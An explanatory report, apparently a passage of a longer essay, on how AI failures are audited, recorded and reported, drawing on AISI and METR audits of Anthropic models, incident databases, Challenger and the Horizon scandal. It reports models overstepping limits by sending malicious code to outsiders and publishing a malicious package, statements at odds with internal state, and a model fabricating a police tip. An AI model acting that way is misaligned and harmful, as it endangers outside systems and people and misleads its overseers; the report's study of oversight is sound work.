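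They then wrote 100 similar scenarios and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. AISI could read the full reasoning of all eight models, which companies don't normally show to rivals.

The models' reasoning also showed that Mythos 5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account, whereas Opus 5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Attack rates alone would make both models look restrained, but Mythos 5 might well attack more often where the obstacles were smaller.

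Anthropic also found this kind of behaviour itself. On 30 July, two days after AISI's incident ended, it disclosed three incidents from its own hacking tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had described milder forms of such recklessness before release. AISI added an independent case, the comparison with other companies' models, and the finding that the model's actions contradicted its answers about harm.

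Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the model had kept stating that the targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. It also exchanged findings and unredacted transcripts with AISI.

Anthropic could examine things that AISI couldn't, including the training process and the model's internal activity. The internal activity gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and didn't find a single one. AISI suspects that training which favours finishing tasks is the cause, but it lacks the data to test this.

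Even the prospect of an audit was useful. While Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, it found a batch that its earlier search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

This kind of cooperation is still mostly voluntary. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (reported in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

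### METR and the factor of two

METR has reviewed Anthropic's account of a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer manage the risks. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) had prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

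In the public version of its next report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

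In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

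Here the developer already had the crucial evidence, and the auditor interpreted it differently and said so publicly. The public still can't check most of that interpretation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the same access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

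The terms between these two organisations varied a good deal even within one autumn. In September, METR made a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's research ability before release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
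|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| November, research speed | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

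Readers often see only that an outside body has reviewed a model. Reviewers who rely on the company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but not failures that the company hasn't written down.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of AI software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software in advance.

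The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require auditors to check whether the software discriminates by age or disability, or whether it picks people who can do the job. Software that picked candidates at random from a large pool would have a ratio close to 1.

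For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. So when no audit report can be found, as was the case for 95% of these employers, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

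The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. An audit of the city's enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in roughly two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

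Better telephone routing would probably not have produced many more useful complaints. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and may not know that software was involved. An 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 30% at the usual 95% confidence level requires the results of about 355 men and 355 women, which the employer has. The strongest argument for having auditors is that people harmed by a system can find it very hard to notice the harm.

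### Reasons not to rely on an audit

Besides having a narrow standard, New York's audits have a conflict of interest. Employers or software vendors usually choose and pay the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants also chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher.

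In a two-year experiment, researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much was due to payment alone. An unpaid auditor, such as METR in its September work, has no fee to lose but still depends on the company for access to the next model.

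Audits also go out of date. METR's November review of the August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. By the time of the review, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Hospital staff who read the Michigan study in 2023 would have needed to know which version of the sepsis model their hospital was running.

Many AI products have no single builder to audit. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an imaginary support chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component finds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's classifier labels these as signs of a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about an employee who was only briefly stressed.

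An auditor who examined only the language model would see that it responded sensibly to the information it received. An auditor of the whole product could see the unwanted report, but not which step caused it. Neumann and Singh argue that current audits mostly examine either the model or the finished application and overlook how the model interacts with the application's other parts. Publishing the model's weights doesn't solve this problem, because the surrounding software can remain hidden.

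The hospital assistant could fail in the same way. Even a model that summarises notes perfectly will omit an allergy if another firm's software cuts off the part of the note that mentions it before the model receives it. The nurse would see the incomplete summary, and each supplier could truthfully report that its own part had passed an audit.

### Audit findings and later failures

Nobody seems to have scored an auditor's dated warnings about a deployed AI system against the failures that followed. The sepsis studies come closest to measuring real performance, because hospitals record who falls ill whether or not anyone is auditing. But they measured models already in use and didn't predict later failures.

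METR's judgment that catastrophic risk was low will be very hard to score, because a catastrophe probably won't occur whether its true chance was one in 10,000 or one in 100.

Anthropic's own pre-release audits clearly missed at least one problem. The company writes that they "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" before the incidents in its hacking tests. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which the model was told it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one to its tests, which should help it recognise the problem if it recurs.

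It is much less clear how often to expect a repeat. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 delivered malicious code 60% of the time, Opus 5 1% and Mythos 5.1 0.3%. Both groups found Mythos 5 the worst, but their figures for the newer models differ by a factor of 30 or more. The groups used different scenarios and definitions of harm, and the models may have recognised some of the tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but neither set of tests measured that.

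## What incident databases show about who noticed

Public incident databases list thousands of AI failures, from invented court precedents to fatal car crashes. Most entries come from news reports, so they show who made a failure public, and that is often not the person who noticed it first.

### From a failure to a database entry

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, and editors review each submission. The OECD builds its incident monitor from groups of articles supplied by a news service, and uses language models to identify which of them describe an incident.

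*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The OECD total is probably inflated, because articles about one incident can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart.

Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they have read about failures. An entry may therefore depend on four people: someone notices the failure, someone tells a journalist, the journalist writes about it, and a reader submits the article. The database's main fields cover the journalist, the submitter, the developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed, but not the person who noticed the failure.

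The submitters are also a small group. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that seven of them had supplied 462 of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, just over 70%. One of the seven is the AIAAIC repository and another is "Anonymous", which may cover many people, but four named people had submitted almost half of the incidents. These four are prolific readers of the news, and their share isn't evidence of who first saw the failures.

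A case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, shows that the people who first notice a failure may not be the ones whose response is recorded. In the summer of 2023, someone reportedly used AI to make fake nude images of female students, and the school learned of it in October. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) follows the case through the database. Some students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private group chats, but the earliest response on record is a letter from one parent to the others.

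### Who makes failures public

*Who Is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) gives the most detailed count of who reveals AI incidents. For the study, researchers at the University of Waterloo read 202 reports of privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and noted who first revealed each incident to the public. Some incidents had several sources, so the numbers add up to more than 202.

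| Who revealed the incident | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and other members of the public | 76 | 38% |
| Journalists and news outlets | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations using AI | 4 | 2% |
| Platforms and other holders of large datasets | 3 | 1% |
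| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| Well-meaning hackers | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

Developers disclosed six incidents, although the researchers held them at least partly responsible for 67. Developers therefore disclosed at most 9% of those 67.

Developers may have noticed more failures than the table records. The researchers suggest that companies may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and the three company postmortems show that a developer can be investigating a fault long before explaining it publicly. Support staff have no category of their own, so the table would not include warnings they gave only to their employer.

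The mix of incidents also raises the share revealed by victims. Fake images, impersonation and similar abuses made up 39% of the cases, while AI errors and malfunctions contributed to only 10%. A student who finds a fake nude picture of herself has discovered someone's abuse of a tool, which is different from a nurse discovering that a tool leaves out allergies. The researchers published their coded data, so somebody could count who revealed the 21 incidents that involved errors, though so few cases would support only a rough comparison.

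Developers could fill some of the gaps by stating in their own accounts when staff first knew of a problem. Richards and colleagues looked for such accounts in the AI Incident Database, which then held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. In 48 incidents, editors had tagged at least one report as a response, a label meant for public statements by the developer or the organisation using the system.

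Only five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. The others recorded the reactions of people such as victims and lawmakers, or remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from a company. Incidents with no identified developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a tagged response, partly because anonymous deepfakes provoked parents and legislators to act.

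The official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages, and a report on a security robot that collided with a toddler. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to improve but gave no substantial account of what they had learned or would change.

### What the 2% figure measures

In MIT's charts of the AI Incident Database, which use a language model to classify the entries, about 2% of incidents count as pre-deployment. This figure is based on when incidents happened, so it doesn't show what share of failures people foresaw.

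When a developer fixes a fault because a tester warned about it, there is no incident to record. If the developer ignores the warning and a patient is harmed, the incident is counted as post-deployment. The share of pre-deployment incidents could therefore be 2% no matter how many failures testers foresaw.

The Waterloo study placed 29 of its 202 incidents in the training stage, and 28 of those involved companies reusing people's data to train AI. In those 28 cases the harm happened early, so they aren't examples of someone predicting a later failure.

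MIT warns that its classifications are only indicative, but reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Better classification wouldn't solve this problem, because the category doesn't measure foresight.

### Looking for earlier warnings

Before releasing the chatbot Tay on Twitter, Microsoft ran user studies and, by its own account, became comfortable with how Tay behaved. Tay began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages within 24 hours, so the public could see the failure almost at once. Microsoft's decision to release Tay after those studies suggests that it didn't expect this failure, at least not on that scale.

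The faults in Epic's sepsis model were much harder to see, and hospital researchers exposed them three years after its release. The database includes a reply from an Epic spokesperson, who said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Epic may have known, then, that the model's performance would depend on local adjustments. But the reply came after the study, so it isn't evidence that anyone had warned hospitals how many cases the model might miss.

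When a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked police car in California, a journalist pointed out that it was the third reported collision with a parked emergency vehicle. Anyone who had read about the first two could have predicted another. Tesla had the same information and presumably more, but the news reports don't cover what its engineers had forecast.

The Waterloo study also describes a whistleblower at an autonomous vehicle company who said it kept marketing and deploying its technology despite knowing about safety problems. If the claim is true, people inside the company could foresee further failures, and the obstacle was getting managers to act. But the account is one side of a dispute, and it became public only because the employee was willing to speak.

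Developers, outside researchers, earlier victims and an employee seem to have noticed the problems in these cases, but the cases are too few and too unusual to rank the groups. None of the accounts includes a dated, specific forecast made before the first failure of its kind.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used interviews and a survey to ask developers which AI failures concerned them, then sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the same categories. Comparing the two can show whether developers worry about the kinds of failure that reach the news, but not whether they foresaw them, because they could have read about many of the incidents before the study.

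The database does hold some material for a better test. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors also collect "issues", which are reports of possible harm that has yet to occur or come to light. A researcher could take all the issues on file at a given date, set rules for matching them to incidents, and count how many were followed by a matching incident within two years. Recording the role of the person who raised each issue would let the researcher compare groups, but only on the warnings they made in public.

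Lead time would still be hard to measure for some failures, because nobody can calculate how early a warning came without a date for the first harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it isn't clear when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process.

### What the databases miss

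Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. In the case of the missing allergy, someone must notice the omission, recognise that the AI system caused it and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must meet the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each step can produce a large difference overall. If a failure has a 50% chance of passing each of the six steps, it has a 1.6% chance of entering the database. If the chance at each step is 80%, it has a 26% chance, about 17 times as high. These percentages are invented, but they show how one group's discoveries could dominate a database even if another group noticed just as many failures.

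Some steps are much easier when a failure is newsworthy. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American customer can spread online within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Individual applicants may not see the pattern or have the money to pursue it, and the lender may replace the model before anybody identifies the problem. *The Guardian* was the most common source of reports in Agarwal and Nene's data, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*.

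This selection probably makes victims, journalists and campaigners look more observant than they are. It leaves out developers who quietly fix faults, and nurses and support staff whose reports stay inside an organisation. Its effect on red teamers and auditors is less clear, because they can publish striking findings but may be bound by confidentiality terms.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. Their estimate gives an idea of how much is missing from incident databases.

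| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations with such a reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The researchers estimated that a conversation of this kind was less likely to go wrong in 2025 than in 2024, but someone who looked only at the entries would think the problem had grown sixfold. The entries and the conversations aren't the same kind of event, since most bad replies don't lead to a death or an injury that a newspaper would report. Three of the 12 entries for 2025 described safety tests, and another three combined many cases.

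The estimates are rough and rest largely on figures that OpenAI published about its own users, which the researchers applied to other companies' chatbots. They could not have used news reports to estimate how common this failure was, and needed a developer to release what it had learned from production traffic.

### What mandatory reporting will add

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days of discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A missing allergy would not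 qualify, and neither would most of the failures in the incident databases.

Members of the public can also file a report confidentially through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a report to cover four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list doesn't require who noticed first, when they noticed or whether anyone had given a warning, though a person could add these facts to the description.

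The public will see little of what people file. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the state must start issuing anonymised annual reports by 1 January 2027. Officials could publish people's roles, such as "user" or "safety tester", without identifying them, if they collected that information.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues write that both states' laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

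The EU's AI Act reaches further, requiring reports of serious incidents from both the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them, so it could cover a hospital as well as its supplier. Providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report too. However, the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. It is unclear whether the forms in New York and the EU will record who noticed first.

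Compulsory reporting could also create a new bias. Developers revealed 3% of the incidents in the Waterloo study, but they will file most of the reports if the law requires them to. They could then appear to notice nearly every failure, even if users still noticed most of them first and told the company.

Other industries learn more by collecting reports from several groups. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting schemes for different workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that 91% were reported. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

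In a hospital emergency department, reports from healthcare workers most often helped identify new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also contributed. Both studies concern detection rather than foresight, but they show that researchers can compare roles when a reporting system records who sent each report.

An AI regulator could get closer to measuring foresight if its reporting form asked who noticed the failure first, when they noticed it, and whether anyone had predicted it. Those three questions would be a modest addition, since some forms in FLARE-AI's survey already have as many as 53 fields.

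Getting honest answers would be harder. Wei and Heim explain that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to report mistakes to an agency that can punish them. A company that admits an employee predicted the failure may be giving the regulator evidence against itself. A confidential scheme, separate from enforcement, might get more candid answers, but the public would depend on whoever runs it to publish the results by role.

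## How warnings travel inside organisations

An employee who foresees a failure still has to tell someone. That person has to believe the warning, have the power to act on it and decide that acting is worthwhile. If any of these steps fails, outsiders see the same result as if nobody had known. Most of the research on this comes from outside AI, including laboratory psychology and studies of the US space programme and an accounting system in British post offices.

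### Why people keep bad news to themselves

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the MUM effect, named for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Participants in their experiment learned that another person needed to phone home for either good or bad news. They were more willing to tell that person which kind of news to expect when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other explanations, such as a grudge against the recipient or an expected punishment for delivering the message.

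People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when the recipient is a stranger. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes a later experiment in which 309 people were most reluctant to share bad news, whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text or by email. The results were more consistent with a private fear of upsetting the recipient than with a wish to look good.

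A tester who tells a manager that a launch should wait differs from someone who finds a postcard. But these experiments removed most of the penalties a workplace can add, so reluctance to give a warning is probably stronger at work.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described those penalties in *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper. They argue that managers who fear criticism, or who assume that staff only look after themselves, teach people that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In a 2003 follow-up, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they hadn't felt able to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as negative. The sample was small, and nobody checked whether the concerns were justified.

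People may also stay quiet to keep the mood pleasant. *The Stupidity Paradox* (2016), a book about life in organisations, mentions IT analysts who prefer to ignore problems rather than spoil an upbeat tone.

Staff may stay silent because they think speaking up is dangerous or because they think it is pointless. Protection from punishment addresses only the first reason, so it does nothing for someone who has raised three concerns and never had a reply.

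In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum sorts organisations by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people use information to gain power, and leaders punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, departments guard their territory and mostly ignore the messenger. In a generative one, information goes to whoever needs it, and managers train people to bring bad news. These types help describe how a warning failed, but a culture is much easier to label after a disaster than before one, and a single company can contain all three.

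### Engineers and managers on the same risk

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people in different positions estimated the same risk and later events allow a check. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

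NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68. If the true risk per mission had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

The engineers were clearly much closer, but the comparison wasn't fair. Feynman collected his estimates after the accident, when engineers had good reason to be gloomy. He also suspected that managers might have given their figure to reassure NASA's funders, in which case it wasn't a sincere forecast.

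A run of successes can make the lower risk estimate feel right. All 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster returned safely. Even if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record gave managers almost no evidence that the risk was a thousand times lower.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how a visible warning came to seem normal. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided that there was enough safety margin and classed the risk as acceptable. They then judged the next case against the previous ones instead of the original design. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

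The engineers had helped to classify the damage as acceptable, and in her view most people followed the rules, so her account is not simply one of managers ignoring engineers who knew of the danger.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended a delay because they feared that cold would stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The commission that investigated the disaster found that the discussion had compared only the flights with seal damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. The link appeared when flights without seal damage were included. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

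The warning was right, but the people who gave it left out half the evidence for it. The reviewers at DEF CON sent back single examples of AI failures for a similar reason.

### The claim that executives know 4% of the problems

Management writers often say that executives know about only 4% of a firm's problems, while middle managers know about 9%, supervisors 74% and front-line staff 100%. Innovisor's *Who is to Blame for the Disconnect Between Employees and Executives?* (2020) attributes these figures to Sidney Yoshida's 1989 study, the "Iceberg of Ignorance". A Lean Journey (2019) traces the study to a talk that Yoshida, a consultant, gave at a quality symposium in Mexico City. Leading for Change's *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance* links it to his work with a single Japanese car-parts company, Calsonic, and says it does not know whether the numbers are accurate.

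A search found no paper or data behind the 4% figure and no account of how anyone counted the problems, so readers cannot yet check it.

Even if the figures were accurate, they would show less than people usually infer from them. Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* quotes a version limited to "front line problems" and warns against naively concluding that line staff know everything. If a problem counts only once a front-line employee has noticed it, those employees know 100% of problems by definition. The count then omits every failure that nobody has yet seen, such as the fault with the yellow circuit boards before the machine reached the factory.

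If the figures are right, most of the blame also lies lower down, between supervisors and middle managers. About seven in eight of the problems that supervisors know about never reach middle managers, a much bigger loss than the one between middle managers and executives. Executives don't need to hear about most problems, so it would be more useful to know what share of the serious ones reach somebody who can fix them, which these figures don't measure.

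### What Fujitsu's support staff wrote down

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its British branches around September 1999. Horizon recorded sales and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. The Post Office held the local operators, known as subpostmasters, responsible for shortfalls. Fujitsu supplied and supported the system.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could show false losses. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they got the system. The Post Office nevertheless maintained for years that the data was always accurate and used it to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and many thousands were held responsible for losses that didn't exist.

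People at the company that built the system knew of the flaw before it could harm most users, and users quickly detected its effects, but neither was enough to stop the harm.

A subpostmaster saw only one branch and often couldn't tell whether a shortfall came from software, a miscount or theft. Fujitsu's support centre received reports of problems from across the country, and its staff recorded incidents in logs called PEAKs and recurring faults in known error logs. In Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge in a case brought by about 555 claimants treated these logs as a very good guide to the truth because staff had written them candidly. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, who worked in support, wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

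The judge's list of faults, Fraser (2019), *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, has 29 entries dated from 1999 to 2018, though several had no effect on branch accounts. The records often contradicted what the Post Office and Fujitsu told others.

| When | What internal records showed | What others were told |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Support staff wrote that a fault was "clearly a bug in the Supplier's Code" | Fujitsu closed the log as "Administrative Response" |
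| 2012 | A subpostmaster reported a loss a week after her computer failed | The Post Office later told the court that she had taken nine months |
| July 2016 | The Post Office's board approved a strategy describing its IT as "not fit for purpose" | Its solicitors told the claimants that the likeliest cause was "human error or dishonest conduct in branches" |
| 2019 | Fujitsu held thousands more known error logs | It disclosed 5,000 of them months after the trial had ended |

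The log in the first row began with an incident in July 1999, before the roll-out. That November, staff noted that the fault could have "a fair bit of business impact". Fujitsu's software supplier denied that the fault was in its code, and a fix in September 2000 didn't work. Fujitsu closed the log in 2002, when the subpostmaster had been gone for some years.

Several teams can handle a report without any of them taking responsibility for an answer. The subpostmaster in the second row asked whether her loss was connected to the computer fault. One helpdesk referred her to another, which asked for an investigation, but it is unclear from the log what investigation followed. Fujitsu staff later noted that the Post Office would have to request the branch's data if it wanted them to look further, and that it might be charged for the request. Fraser did not decide whether Horizon had caused this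 loss.

Some warnings went to no one in particular. In 2012 a fault stopped one branch's data from reaching the Post Office's central accounts for 43 days. Fujitsu was already sending the Post Office a daily report that listed such delays. While investigating the fault, Chambers wrote, "This report should be monitored (by ?)".

Warnings can also stall after they reach senior managers. Computer Weekly reported one Horizon fault, the Dalmellington bug, in 2015. On 1 July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, read a blog post about it and asked for a report answering each point. A senior colleague requested an urgent review, then told the same people later that day to "stand down". The Post Office blacked out the reason in the emails it gave the court, and Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for the instruction.

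Information also failed to pass between the two companies. Fujitsu's staff sometimes debated in the logs whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about a fault. Fraser found that Fujitsu had kept quiet about the extent to which it could alter branch data remotely, which led the Post Office to make misleading public statements. A hospital that buys an AI assistant similarly depends on its supplier to tell it about faults and about what the supplier can change remotely.

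Horizon was an accounting program, and support staff could often trace a wrong balance to a specific fault. Support staff at an AI company would find it much harder to show why a language model had left out an allergy once in 10,000 conversations. Their logs may therefore contain fewer statements as clear as "this is a bug", and managers would find the logs easier to dismiss.

### Red teamers who were told to lose

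AI companies employ red teamers to report problems, which should make bad news easier to deliver, but the work can start late. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or were close to it, including five university researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described some that began just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date.

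One participant said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should "let the blue team win" (the defenders) to avoid trouble later. Another had tested weather-prediction software. His team got into the system, paused its sensors and generated false reports of disasters. The company's leaders first thought the fake reports might make good material for social media. When they understood what the attack implied, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The team disabled the features its attacks relied on, but the defenders still had no way to fix the underlying weakness.

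Red teamers tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester who thinks a product's basic design is unsafe has to persuade the people who approved that design.

Other companies limited in advance what their testers could find. One participant worked on software that wrote comments on a social media site. His team of four divided up a list of banned keywords and discussed only those. Another participant received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said his employer aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst company and the safest would lose customers.

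Closeness to developers also had a drawback. One participant said that red teamers who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to look for the faults that training suggested, and became less creative. The access that helped Anthropic's auditing teams find a hidden objective might therefore narrow a search in other cases.

Ren and colleagues recruited participants partly through recommendations from earlier ones, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The interviews give mainly the testers' side. They show how managers can discourage a warning, but not how often this happens or how many of the discouraged warnings were right. Chinese companies must also follow China's rules on content, so the keyword lists may be less common elsewhere.

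### A false tip that nobody read

Sometimes a warning sits in an organisation's records even though no one is trying to hide it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, and submitted the form.

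The police department's notification email went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic made it public on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The list was in effect Anthropic's forecast of the harm the model might do, and it was incomplete. A police officer who handles tips might have suggested adding forms, but had no reason to know that a test was taking place.

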